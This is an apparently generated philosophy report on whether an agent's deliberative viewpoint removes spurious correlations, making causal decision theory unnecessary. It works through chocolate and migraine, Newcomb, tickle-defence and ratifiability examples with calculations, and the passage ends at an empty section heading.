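# Does an agent's own viewpoint remove spurious correlations, and does that make causal decision theory unnecessary?

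## Spurious correlations and the case for a causal theory of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will lead to. The usual method is to assign a value to each possible outcome of an act, weight that value by how probable the outcome is if she performs the act, and add up the results. She should choose the act with the highest total, which is called its expected value. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret "if she performs the act". In evidential decision theory, the agent treats the supposition that she performs the act as evidence and asks how probable each outcome is given that evidence. In causal decision theory, she asks what the act would cause and ignores anything it merely indicates.

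In most everyday choices, the two rules give the same advice. Studying is evidence that a student will pass an exam because it helps her pass. The rules seem to give different advice when an act is correlated with an outcome that it does nothing to produce. Philosophers developed causal decision theory in the 1970s largely because they thought the evidential rule gave bad advice in such cases. The philosopher Huw Price and several others have since replied that the problem disappears if we use the probabilities that the agent herself should assign while she is choosing. If they are right, a theory of rational choice may not need the concept of causation. Price goes further and tries to explain what causes are by starting from the agent's point of view.

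### Correlation without causation

A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, measured from 0 (she is certain that it is false) to 1 (she is certain that it is true). Her conditional credence in B given A is the credence she gives to B on the supposition that A is true. Probability theory has a matching quantity, conditional probability:

P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

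If 38 out of 100 people eat chocolate on a certain day, and 23 of those 38 get a migraine, the probability of migraine given chocolate is 23/38, or about 0.61.

This definition does not mention causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss because the first result is evidence about the bias, but the first toss does not affect the second. Unlike causation, probability-raising is also symmetric. Whenever A makes B more probable, B makes A more probable. Glynn (2011) points out in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* that if causing an event were simply raising its probability, every effect would be a cause of its own causes.

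Glynn's other standard example is a barometer. A storm is more probable when the reading falls, but nobody can start a storm by tampering with the needle. Low air pressure is a common cause of both the falling reading and the storm. A correlation like this, between two things neither of which causes the other, is called a spurious correlation. The correlation is real, and a sailor is right to heed it, but it is a mistake to treat it as a causal link.

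Someone who already knows the air pressure has nothing more to learn about the storm from the barometer (assuming that pressure is the only thing connecting them). Philosophers express this by saying that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm. In general, Z screens off X from Y when, once one knows Z, learning X does not change the probability of Y:

P(Y | Z & X) = P(Y | Z).

Common causes typically screen off their separate effects from one another in this way. So does a middle link in a causal chain. If X causes Z and Z causes Y, then knowing Z can make X uninformative about Y.

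### The chocolate case

A spurious correlation is a problem for evidential decision theory only if one side of it is something an agent can decide to do, and a barometer reading is not a choice. Price (1991), in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, observes that spurious correlations are central to the case for the causal theory, and he gives an example to which *Egan and Agents* applies both rules. In the example, doctors discover that chocolate does not cause migraine. Instead, a hidden bodily state, S, makes people want chocolate and later gives them a migraine. This is good news for a chocolate lover who suffers from migraines, since she would gain nothing by giving chocolate up.

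Suppose that 30 per cent of people have S on a given day. Of those who have it, 80 per cent eat chocolate, against 20 per cent of those who do not. Migraine follows with probability 0.9 in people with S and 0.1 in everyone else, whatever they eat. In a population of 1,000 the expected counts are these:

| | Eat chocolate | Of these, get a migraine | Abstain | Of these, get a migraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
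| With S (300) | 240 | 216 | 60 | 54 |
| Without S (700) | 140 | 14 | 560 | 56 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 380 | 230 | 620 | 110 |

Whether or not they eat chocolate, nine in ten people with S get a migraine, as do one in ten people without S. So S screens off chocolate from migraine. In the population as a whole, however, 230 of the 380 people who eat chocolate get a migraine (0.605), compared with 110 of the 620 who abstain (0.177). This gap arises entirely because 63 per cent of the eaters have S, compared with about 10 per cent of the abstainers.

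Now let chocolate be worth 1 to the agent and a migraine −10, and let the values add, so that chocolate followed by a migraine is worth −9. The evidential rule weights each outcome O by its probability conditional on the act A:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × value(O)

If the agent takes over the population frequencies as her own conditional credences, the sums are

V(eat) = 1 − (10 × 0.605) = −5.05
V(abstain) = 0 − (10 × 0.177) = −1.77

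and abstaining comes out well ahead.

The causal rule has several formulations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker made in a letter of 1972, used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then O would follow". Brian Skyrms and David Lewis reached the same recommendations in ordinary cases by another route, and it is the easier one to calculate with. One lists the ways things might stand with respect to everything the agent cannot influence, works out the expected value of the act under each, and averages them:

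U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(O | K & A) × value(O)

Here K stands for each possible arrangement of the factors outside the agent's influence, and the outer sum runs over all of them. In the chocolate case there are two, S and its absence. With S, eating is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and abstaining −9. Without S, eating is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and abstaining −1. Therefore

U(eat) = (0.3 × −8) + (0.7 × 0) = −2.4
U(abstain) = (0.3 × −9) + (0.7 × −1) = −3.4

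Eating wins by exactly 1, the value of the chocolate, and it would win by the same margin however common S was.

One can write the evidential rule in the same form, and then the disagreement shrinks to a single term. The causal rule weights the two situations by P(K), the plain probability that the agent has S or lacks it. The evidential rule weights them by P(K | A), the probability that she has it or lacks it given what she does. Everything else in the two calculations is identical. Since S adds 0.8 to the probability of a migraine, and a migraine costs 10, having S costs the agent 8, so the evidential comparison comes to

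V(eat) − V(abstain) = 1 − 8 × [P(S | eat) − P(S | abstain)].

The evidential rule therefore favors abstaining only if the probability of S given eating exceeds the probability of S given abstaining by more than 0.125. With the population figures, the difference is 0.632 − 0.097, or about 0.535, which is more than four times that threshold.

With these values, a defender of the evidential theory needs only to bring the difference below 0.125, not to show that the agent's choice carries no information about S. But the threshold depends on the stakes. If a migraine were worth −100, any difference above 0.0125 would favour abstaining, so a reply that merely weakens the correlation will not cover every case of this type. The figure of −5.05 follows from the evidential rule plus the assumption that the agent should base her credences about her own act on the frequencies, as a statistician would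 for a stranger's act. Price rejects that assumption.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar case from the 1950s, when tobacco companies answered the evidence on smoking and cancer by suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The companies assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. The chapter assigns a value of 1 to smoking and −10 to cancer, with conditional credences in cancer of 0.8 for those who smoke and 0.2 for those who do not. The evidential totals are −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking, and they would be the same if smoking did cause cancer. An agent who followed the evidential rule with these credences would therefore not smoke, whether or not the companies' story was true, because smoking would be bad news either way. Lewis had this sort of result in mind when he accused the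 evidential theory of "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news".

### Causes and effective strategies

The argument so far relies on the intuition that giving up chocolate would be pointless. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, gave it a more general basis. She began with a letter from TIAA, a company that sells insurance to college teachers. The company admitted that it would not be true to tell her that she would live longer if she owned one of its policies, but added that its policyholders live longer, on average, than people insured by commercial firms that serve the general public. This is presumably because college teachers tend to live long. Buying a policy is thus associated with long life but does not help someone live longer.

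Cartwright took it to be a matter of fact that some strategies work and others do not. Spraying oil on swamps stops the spread of malaria and burying contaminated blankets does not, and this was true before anyone had a theory about it. She asked what sort of law this difference depends on, distinguishing laws of association, which describe how often two things occur together, from causal laws, which describe what makes things happen. If laws of association were enough, a strategy would be effective whenever it made the goal more probable, but by that test buying the insurance policy is an effective way to prolong life. As Cartwright acknowledged, Gibbard and Harper had already objected that such an increase in probability may be spurious.

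Her remedy is to hold fixed the other causes of the goal. Take every possible arrangement K of the remaining causal factors, ask how probable the goal G is with the strategy A under each, and average the answers using the probabilities of the arrangements themselves. The strategy is effective if and only if

Σ P(G | A & K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K).

In the chocolate case, suppose the goal is to escape a migraine and the strategy is to abstain. Both sides equal (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.66, so abstaining is not an effective strategy, although abstainers escape migraines far more often than eaters. The causal rule uses the average on the left, and Cartwright remarked that her formula has the same structure as Skyrms's proposal.

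The formula contains only ordinary probabilities, but Cartwright argues that it still depends on causal knowledge, because K must hold fixed all the causal factors for the goal and nothing else. Sorting a population by a further variable can make an association vanish or reverse, an effect that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. She illustrated this with admissions to the graduate school at Berkeley. The school rejected a larger share of its women applicants than of its men, but within most of the 85 departments women did about as well as men or better. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants, which seemed to clear the university of discrimination. Nobody would have accepted that defence if the gap had disappeared only when someone sorted the applicants by their skill at roller skating. The two ways of sorting could produce the same pattern of numbers, but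 people treat them differently because they already know that applying to a crowded department can cause a rejection and that skill at roller skating does not.

She concluded that two worlds could match in all their laws of association and still differ in their causal laws. The chocolate case supports this. Every number in the table could stay the same if chocolate triggered S, which then brought on the migraine. S would be a link in a chain instead of a common cause, but it would still screen off chocolate from migraine. In this second world, giving up chocolate does prevent migraines. S is no longer a factor outside the agent's influence, so the causal rule gives −5.05 for eating and −1.77 for abstaining, the same totals that looked like a mistake before. A doctor could not tell the two worlds apart from the frequencies alone, but might do so by checking whether S comes before or after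 the chocolate.

Cartwright's own paper, however, leaves an opening for the evidential side. Her formula reduces to the simple conditional probability whenever the strategy is uncorrelated with the other causal factors (P(K | A) = P(K)). An agent for whom that equation holds gets the causal answer from the evidential rule. Defenders of evidential decision theory try in various ways to show that a rational agent who is deciding what to do meets this condition.

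### Newcomb's problem

The most famous case against the evidential rule is an earlier one, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. In the version used in Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), the agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right about 99 per cent of the time has already forecast her choice. If he forecast that she would take only the opaque box, he put $1,000,000 in it, and if he forecast that she would take both, he left it empty. She knows all of this.

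With money as the measure of value, the evidential rule gives

V(one box) = (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = $990,000
V(two boxes) = (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000

For the causal rule, let α be the agent's credence that the opaque box is empty. Her choice cannot alter what the predictor has already done, so α is the same whichever option she is considering:

U(one box) = (1 − α) × $1,000,000
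U(two boxes) = $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,000,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of α, just as eating the chocolate was better by 1 however common S is. Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between maximising expected utility and the principle of dominance, under which an agent should choose an option that is better in every possible state of the world, provided the choice does not affect which state holds. Later writers mostly treat it as a conflict between two ways of calculating expected value, as this report does.

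The conflict does not require a near-perfect predictor. Under the evidential rule, taking one box is better whenever the probability of finding the million is more than 0.001 higher given one box than given two. If the predictor is equally good at forecasting both choices, an accuracy just above 50.05 per cent is enough. But the correlation must survive when the agent considers her own choice.

Newcomb's problem is mathematically similar to the chocolate case, and more so if we suppose that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the forecast. Yet hardly anyone thinks the migraine sufferer should give up chocolate, whereas philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether to take one box or two, and Lewis, himself a two-boxer, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". The medical case is therefore better evidence against the evidential theory, if the theory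 really does imply that she should abstain. Newcomb's problem is useful separately because the correlation it stipulates looks much harder to explain away.

### What "needed" could mean

We might need causal decision theory for its verdicts, for the information it draws on, or for its explanation of why a choice is rational. Philosophers who agree about whether we need it for one of these may still disagree about another.

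The most familiar dispute is over verdicts. Causal decision theory is needed for its verdicts if there is some decision in which the evidential rule, correctly applied, ranks the wrong act highest. Ellery Eells denied that such a decision exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an agent who reflects on her own evidence will reach the causal theory's recommendations without any causal apparatus, and will even take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle which theory is right. On that view, the chocolate case does not refute the evidential theory, and any real difference in verdicts has to come from stranger examples.

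Even if the verdicts always agreed, the agent might still have to know what causes what in order to reach them. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes how sophisticated versions of evidential decision theory deal with spurious correlations by, in effect, holding fixed the variables that produce them, such as S, before reading off the probabilities. But somebody has to pick out those variables, and if Cartwright is right, that requires causal knowledge. Needing this knowledge is compatible with the evidential rule. A doctor's report that S causes migraine and that chocolate does not is evidence like any other, and an agent can let it shape her conditional credences without adopting a new rule of choice.

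Cartwright drew the stronger conclusion that causal laws are objective features of the world over and above the associations. Ismael and Price, in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, accept her question but suggest a different answer, that agents need to represent causes because of something about the situation of being an agent. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that older theories that build causation out of probabilities alone cannot satisfactorily explain why the scientific methods for inferring causes from correlations succeed. If he is right, an evidentialist who relies on the results of those methods still needs to explain what those results are about.

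The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines causal decision theory partly by the claim that explaining what makes a choice rational requires appealing to causes. A causalist and an evidentialist might both tell the migraine sufferer to eat the chocolate, but for different reasons. The causalist's reason is that abstaining would not prevent the migraine. The evidentialist's reason is that eating would not be bad news, given everything the sufferer knows. Vassend insists that a complete theory should reach its verdicts in the right way, and he warns that the difference between the theories disappears if both sides may justify their probabilities however they please. If an evidentialist set her credences by first working out what the chocolate would cause, then claimed to have consulted only the evidence, she would have the right answer, but a causalist could fairly reply that she had reached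 it by causal reasoning.

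## Probability as the deliberating agent sees it

An evidentialist who thinks the migraine sufferer should eat the chocolate has to justify conditional credences on which eating it is no sign of S, without first working out what chocolate causes. Price thinks such credences come with being the person who makes the choice. He credits the idea to a rough 1929 manuscript by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

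### Ramsey's remark

In *General Propositions and Causality*, Ramsey asked what we believe about the future that we do not believe about the past. We think of the past as settled. Ramsey pointed out that present events are often evidence of past ones, so this cannot mean that the present is irrelevant to how probable we should think a past event. He instead made a claim about the agent's own choices: "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". A volition is an act of will, and it is irrelevant to an event if supposing it leaves the event's probability unchanged. While the agent is choosing, her act affects only the probability of future events, though other people, and the agent herself later, may treat it as evidence about the past.

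Price's *The practical arrow* illustrates this with an angel from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a certain kind of doughnut. The angel, who does not know where the woman he loves grew up, can sensibly hope that she picks one, because that would suggest she is a native Berliner. But it would make no sense for her to pick one in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. The angel is trying to find out what she will do, whereas she is deciding what to do. Ramsey had drawn the same distinction earlier in the manuscript. He wrote that when we ask what will result if we do p, we are not trying to discover whether p is true, because we have the power to make it true or false.

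In the chocolate case, S is already present when the agent chooses, so by Ramsey's remark her eating is irrelevant, for her, to whether she has it. The migraine comes later, and Ramsey allowed that acts can affect the probability of later events, so his remark does not cover it directly. But S screens off chocolate from migraine. If eating tells her nothing about S, it can tell her nothing about the migraine either:

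P(migraine | eat) = (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.34

The sum for abstaining is the same, so her credence in a migraine is 0.34 whether she supposes that she abstains or that she doesn't. This is also the frequency of migraine in the whole population.

Ramsey's concession about the agent's later self seems to conflict with the standard rule for revising beliefs, which says that someone who learns only A should adopt her previous credence in S given A. While she is choosing, the agent's credence in S given that she eats is 0.3. If she may look back an hour later and read her act as a statistician would, her credence in S rises to 0.63, although all she seems to have learned is that she ate. Anyone who accepts Ramsey's whole remark must either give up the standard rule here or say what else she has learned. Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, accepts that the same person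 may properly assign different probabilities when she is choosing and when she is not. A critic can still ask why she should ignore, while choosing, bad news she can foresee.

### The ultimate contingency

Ramsey did not argue for his remark, but he ended the passage with the hint that my present action is in a sense "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". A contingency is something that could go either way. When we deliberate, we start from each possible act and trace its consequences forward in time, without working out the act itself from anything earlier. Price (1993) used Ramsey's phrase as the subtitle of his paper *The Direction of Causation*.

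Price explains the hint by a familiar conflict between knowledge and choice. It is odd to say that you know how you will vote but are still making up your mind. On Price's reading, Ramsey extends the point from knowledge to credence, so an agent cannot take herself to have evidence about what she will do while she is still deliberating about it. Evidence works in both directions. If eating the chocolate would raise her credence in S, then learning that she had S would raise her credence that she will eat it. Since she cannot treat anything as evidence about her act while deliberating, she cannot treat her act as evidence about S. She therefore treats her free acts as independent of everything except their effects.

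Ramsey wrote of the past, whereas this version excludes everything except effects. Price prefers the broader wording because of an argument by Michael Dummett (1964). Dummett held that someone could coherently believe she was affecting a past event, as long as she did not think she could find out about the event before she acted. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, builds this condition into a general description of deliberation. A deliberator sorts matters of fact into those she can settle by her choice, directly or indirectly, and those she treats as fixed. She must treat as fixed whatever she knows, or could in principle know, before choosing, because she cannot use a fact as an input to her decision and also regard it as something the decision will settle.

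The chocolate case makes this argument somewhat harder to defend because S is hidden. If a blood test could reveal S before the agent reaches for the chocolate, S is knowable in advance and so counts as fixed. But if no test could reveal it, the conflict between knowledge and choice gives her no reason to count it as fixed. Even if S is fixed, it doesn't follow that S is probabilistically independent of the act. Causalists hold that the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem are fixed, yet most of them grant that taking only that box would be good news about what is inside. To get from "I cannot decide whether I have S" to "my eating is no evidence that I have S", Price needs the stronger premise that nothing, known or unknown, is evidence for an agent about the act she is considering.

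### Agent probability

Peter Menzies and Huw Price turned the agent's viewpoint into a definition in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). The agent probability of B given A is the probability of B, assessed from the agent's perspective, on the supposition that she freely realises A. Menzies and Price count A as a means to B when B is more probable given that one realises A than given that one prevents it:

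P_agent(B | A) > P_agent(B | not-A)

They then based a theory of causation on this condition. In the chocolate case, if eating is irrelevant to S, the agent probability of a migraine is 0.34 whether or not the agent eats chocolate, so eating chocolate is not a means to getting a migraine and abstaining is not a means to avoiding one.

Menzies and Price argued that spurious correlations disappear when an agent supposes that she brings an event about freely, because the supposition gives the event a new history. If I suppose that I push a barometer's needle down myself, its fall begins with my decision and is no longer evidence about the air pressure. As Price recalls, he and Menzies thought that other philosophers had overlooked probability as the agent sees it because of a tradition, going back to David Hume, that treats people as observers of the world and neglects that they also act on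 it.

The barometer is an easy example, since air pressure has no influence on whether people tamper with needles. The chocolate example is harder because S makes people want chocolate, and people who want chocolate tend to decide to eat it. A history that begins with the agent's decision therefore leaves S out only if S played no part in the decision. Menzies and Price ask the agent to suppose a free act, but this removes the spurious correlation only if a free act is one that S did not influence. The evidentialist then has to show that a real migraine sufferer, whose craving may well come from S, is entitled to think of her own choice as free of S's influence.

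Menzies and Price disagreed about what sort of probability they had defined. Price took agent probabilities to be evidential, meaning that they are the conditional credences a person should have while choosing, and that the evidential rule can use them without modification. Menzies thought they required objective chances, which are probabilities that belong to the world rather than to anyone's beliefs, together with a causal theory of choice. In a later reply to the philosopher James Woodward, Price wrote that the joint paper's wording was partly a compromise, because Menzies was more of a realist than he was.

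If Menzies is right, agent probabilities cannot make causal decision theory unnecessary, because interpreting them requires that theory. They would still give the right answer about chocolate, but this would not support the evidential theory. Only Price's interpretation supports the claim that an evidential theory is enough. In his later work, Price uses the term "agentive conditional credences" for the credences in outcomes given acts that he thinks an evidential agent needs, assessed from her own point of view. He denies that this makes them a matter of personal opinion. Agents with different evidence will have different credences, but he thinks we can make these probabilities objective in the same ways as others.

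### The independence claim

Let P be an agent's credences while she is deliberating, let A₁, A₂ and so on be the acts open to her, and let X be any proposition about matters that her choice does not affect. The independence claim is that, for every such X and every pair of options,

P(X | Aᵢ) = P(X | Aⱼ)

Independence is more commonly written as P(X | A) = P(X). This is equivalent to the earlier equation for an agent who has credences in her own options, since P(X) is then an average of her conditional credences, and if those are all equal, their average is the same number. But some philosophers deny that she has such credences while deliberating. The usual definition of P(X | A) divides by P(A), so it would not apply on their view. Ramsey, in a passage that Price quotes, thought that when p is something we are deciding, we can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree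 of belief in p. The earlier equation makes sense on that view too, if we treat conditional credences as basic rather than defining them by division.

If the independence claim is true, the evidential and causal rules always agree. They differ only in that the evidential rule uses P(K | A) as weights and the causal rule uses P(K), and these are equal because nothing in K is an effect of the act. In the chocolate case, both rules then recommend eating, however bad a migraine is, since the correlation between eating and S is exactly zero. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to take both boxes, unless she thinks her choice affects the forecast.

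The claim would be empty if "effects" meant only whatever still depends on the act from the agent's viewpoint, because it would then mean that her acts are independent of everything except what depends on them. For the claim to have content, she needs some other way to tell which correlations will persist when she acts freely, and critics suspect that she can do this only by relying on the idea of a cause. In the chocolate example, she cannot tell from the frequencies alone what her credence in a migraine should be, because they are identical in both worlds. If S is a common cause, eating should leave that credence at 0.34, but if chocolate triggers S, eating should raise it to 0.605.

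### Two kinds of screening off

Philosophers sometimes sum up the agent's special position in the slogan "deliberation screens prediction". An agent's act may be uninformative for her either because of something she knows or because of how she supposes the act to come about, and a defender of the evidential theory has to justify each of these differently. The slogan suggests the first, which is screening off in the usual sense, where a known third factor makes one thing uninformative about another.

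Suppose the agent learns from a reliable blood test that she has S. Her credence in a migraine is now 0.9 whether she eats or abstains. If she learns that she does not have S, it is 0.1 either way. S may still be influencing her choice, but her choice gives her no further evidence about S. She must be nearly certain that she has S, however, before eating becomes the better option under the evidential rule. If the test leaves her only 90 per cent sure, and the population figures otherwise hold for her, then her credence in S is 0.97 given that she eats and 0.69 given that she abstains. The difference of 0.28 is well above the threshold of 0.125, so under the evidential rule she should still give up the chocolate. After a positive test, she would have to be more than 96 per cent sure for that to change.

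Now suppose she has had no test and remains 30 per cent confident that she has S. She thinks of eating the chocolate as a free act that S did nothing to cause. Her credence stays at 0.3 for S and 0.34 for a migraine, whichever option she supposes she takes. She has learned nothing about her body, and her act is uninformative because she has assumed that S has no link to it.

An objector can ask whether the tested agent really knows enough. The untested agent doesn't claim to know whether she has S, so the objection to her is instead that her supposition may be false, because the craving that S produces may be causing her choice. Showing that people often know their own desires would not answer this objection, since a desire she knows about can still cause her choice. Similarly, showing that a choice is free in some important sense would not establish that the agent knows about its hidden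 causes.

### Possible grounds for independence

The independence claim could rest on the agent's knowledge of her own desires, as in the tickle defence. If S influences choices only by making people want chocolate, an agent who notices how strongly she wants it may already have all the information about S that her choice could provide.

Her reasons for choosing might also matter. People in the population mostly eat chocolate because they feel like it. Someone who abstains to avoid having S has an unusual reason, so the population figures may not apply to her. Price makes the same point about the doughnut, arguing that choosing one in order to have grown up in Berlin would undermine the usual connection between doughnuts and Berlin childhoods.

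Some philosophers argue instead that, because an agent's act is free, she cannot treat it as something to predict while she is still deciding whether to perform it, and so cannot use it as evidence in the ordinary way. Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of this view in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, though they think many of the disagreements about it are over terminology.

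Finally, an agent who decides for herself might do something similar to a researcher running an experiment, who breaks the connection between chocolate and S by tossing a coin to decide who gets chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons to doubt that free action is enough for a theory of causation, and replaces free action with the more exact idea of an intervention.

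## Self-knowledge and the tickle defence

The tickle defence starts from the fact that a migraine sufferer usually notices that she wants chocolate before she decides whether to eat it. If she has already learned from the craving everything that her choice could reveal about S, eating is no further bad news. The name comes from versions of the story in which the agent feels a sensation, or "tickle", that reveals the hidden state. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a person facing Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in the little finger only if the million is in the box.

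The argument makes three assumptions. S influences the agent's choice only through her desires and beliefs, she knows what those desires and beliefs are, and nothing connected with S interferes between her decision and her act. If R is a full description of her desires and beliefs, it follows that

P(S | R & eat) = P(S | R & abstain) = P(S | R).

This is screening off in the usual sense, so the agent can accept that S caused her craving and that the craving caused her choice.

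### The craving calculation

The calculations in this section are this report's own, except where the text credits them to someone else. Let K be the craving. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with S have it, against 10 per cent of everyone else. Of those with the craving, 87.5 per cent eat chocolate, against 12.5 per cent of those without it, and S makes no further difference. These figures fit the original table:

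P(eat | S) = (0.9 × 0.875) + (0.1 × 0.125) = 0.8
P(eat | no S) = (0.1 × 0.875) + (0.9 × 0.125) = 0.2

In a population of 1,000, 340 people have the craving, and 270 of them have S. An agent who notices a craving should therefore have a credence of 270/340, or 0.794, that she has S. Eating doesn't change this, because people with the craving are equally likely to eat whether or not they have S. Her credence in a migraine is 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.794) = 0.735 for either option, so

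V(eat) = 1 − 7.35 = −6.35
V(abstain) = 0 − 7.35 = −7.35

If she notices that she has no craving, her credence in S is only 30/660, or 0.045, and the values are −0.36 for eating and −1.36 for abstaining. Eating is better by exactly 1 in both cases, as it is under the causal rule.

The defence also gives the right answer if chocolate triggers S. In that world, a craving leads to eating and eating leads to S, so knowing about the craving doesn't remove the correlation between eating and S. Among people with the craving, 63 per cent of eaters would still have S, compared with 10 per cent of abstainers, so the evidential rule would still recommend abstaining. The frequencies of S, chocolate and migraine could not distinguish these two worlds, but frequencies that include the craving can, if the agent already knows to look at it.

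### When introspection is fallible

Now suppose the agent can be wrong about whether she has the craving. Her introspection is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not she has it, and its errors are independent of S and of what she does.

Suppose she seems to have a craving. Of the 340 people in 1,000 who have one, 306 seem to have it, and so do 66 of the 660 who don't. Within this group of 372, the probability that an eater really has a craving is

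(306 × 0.875) / [(306 × 0.875) + (66 × 0.125)] = 0.970

and for an abstainer it is

(306 × 0.125) / [(306 × 0.125) + (66 × 0.875)] = 0.398.

A real craving raises the probability of S from 0.045 to 0.794, an increase of 0.749. The difference that eating makes to her credence in S is therefore 0.749 × (0.970 − 0.398) = 0.428. This is well above the threshold of 0.125, so the evidential rule tells her to abstain. The same steps give the other rows:

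| Accuracy | What she seems to find | Credence in S if she eats | Credence in S if she abstains | Difference | Evidential advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Craving | 0.772 | 0.344 | 0.428 | Abstain |
| 90% | No craving | 0.260 | 0.052 | 0.208 | Abstain |
| 99% | Craving | 0.792 | 0.704 | 0.088 | Eat |
| 99% | No craving | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.026 | Eat |

The advice changes when her self-knowledge is about 98.5 per cent accurate if she seems to have a craving, and about 94.6 per cent accurate if she doesn't. If the migraine is worth −100 instead of −10, she would need to be right almost 99.9 per cent of the time when she seems to have a craving. The tickle defence therefore needs very accurate self-knowledge, and the accuracy it needs increases with the stakes.

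### Eells's version

Hidden causes don't always produce anything as obvious as a craving. Eells avoided this problem in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality* by using the agent's whole set of beliefs and desires, R, as the signal. He assumed that a hidden cause, S, can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best when she evaluates her options rationally, and that she believes this about herself. S can therefore affect her choice only through R, which philosophers call a "metatickle".

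This version also covers Newcomb's problem. The predictor must be responding to some feature of the agent that also shapes her choice. If that feature works through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, choosing one box gives her no further evidence that the million is there. She should then take both boxes under the evidential rule.

Huttegger notes that Eells's basic argument leaves it unclear whether the relevant beliefs and desires are those the agent starts with or those she has after deliberating. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, held that she acts on those she has at the end of deliberation.

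### Ratifiability

Jeffrey also proposed a test that doesn't require the agent to identify a craving or anything else behind her choice. It separates deciding on an act from carrying it out. An option is ratifiable if, on the supposition that she has finally decided on it, carrying it out still looks at least as good as doing anything else:

V(A | decide on A) ≥ V(B | decide on A), for every alternative B.

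Suppose deciding to eat chocolate is as strong a sign of S as eating it is in the population, and carrying out the decision gives her no further evidence about S. If she has decided to abstain, her credence in a migraine is 0.177 whatever she does next, so abstaining is worth −1.77 and eating −0.77. If she has decided to eat, abstaining is worth −6.05 and eating −5.05. Eating is better in both cases, so only eating is ratifiable. By the same reasoning, only taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem.

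However, ratifiability is a new requirement that doesn't follow from the evidential rule. Under the original rule, she should abstain, because the value of abstaining if she decides to abstain (−1.77) is higher than the value of eating if she decides to eat (−5.05). An evidentialist who wants her to ignore that comparison needs a further reason.

Ratifiability can also disagree with causal decision theory. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses an example by Eells and William Harper in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose option C:

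| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast "not C" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If she decides on C, the forecast was probably C, and she would do better to switch to A. If she decides on A, the forecast was probably "not C", and she would do better to switch to B. Only B is ratifiable. The causal rule recommends B if her credence that the predictor forecast C is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is higher. The unmodified evidential rule recommends C, since choosing C makes the payoff of 4 almost certain. An agent who begins with a credence of 0.6 that the predictor forecast C gets a different answer from each of the three rules. Eells and Harper think B is correct. Armendt thinks she should follow the causal rule, and sees no reason to reject an option just because she would be dissatisfied with it after deciding on it.

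### Deliberation that stalls

Jeffrey assumed that by the end of deliberation the agent has nothing new to learn from her act. Brian Skyrms questioned whether an evidential agent would always reach that point. In his model, her credence that she will perform an act rises whenever that act has the higher evidential value. The correlation fades as she becomes nearly certain which option she will choose, because by then she has learned which attitudes are leading her to choose it.

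Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, but it is easy to adapt to the chocolate case. Let p be her credence that she will eat. Suppose that eating would raise the probability of S by 0.535 when p is 0.5, and that this difference shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), reaching zero when she is certain of either option. At first abstaining looks better, so p falls. When p reaches about 0.06, the difference is down to 0.125 and the two options tie. If p fell any further, eating would look better and p would rise again. She therefore remains almost sure, but never certain, that she will abstain. She ends up certain that she will eat only if p starts above about 0.94.

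Huttegger asks why a careful agent would stop deliberating because two options tie. As long as her act still seems to be evidence about whether the million is there, she may learn more by examining her own attitudes. In Huttegger's model, her credence that the million is there if she takes one box and her credence that it is there if she takes both keep moving closer together, even when the options tie, and stay equal once they meet. She may lean towards one box at first, but she ends up certain that she will take both.

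This model assumes that self-examination removes the correlation, and shows where deliberation then leads. Huttegger accepts that the assumption sometimes fails, for example when the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Such an agent believes that something other than her credences, her values and her decision rule is influencing her choice. Huttegger says she doesn't act "with integrity", and claims agreement between the theories only for agents who do.

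### Partly rational agents

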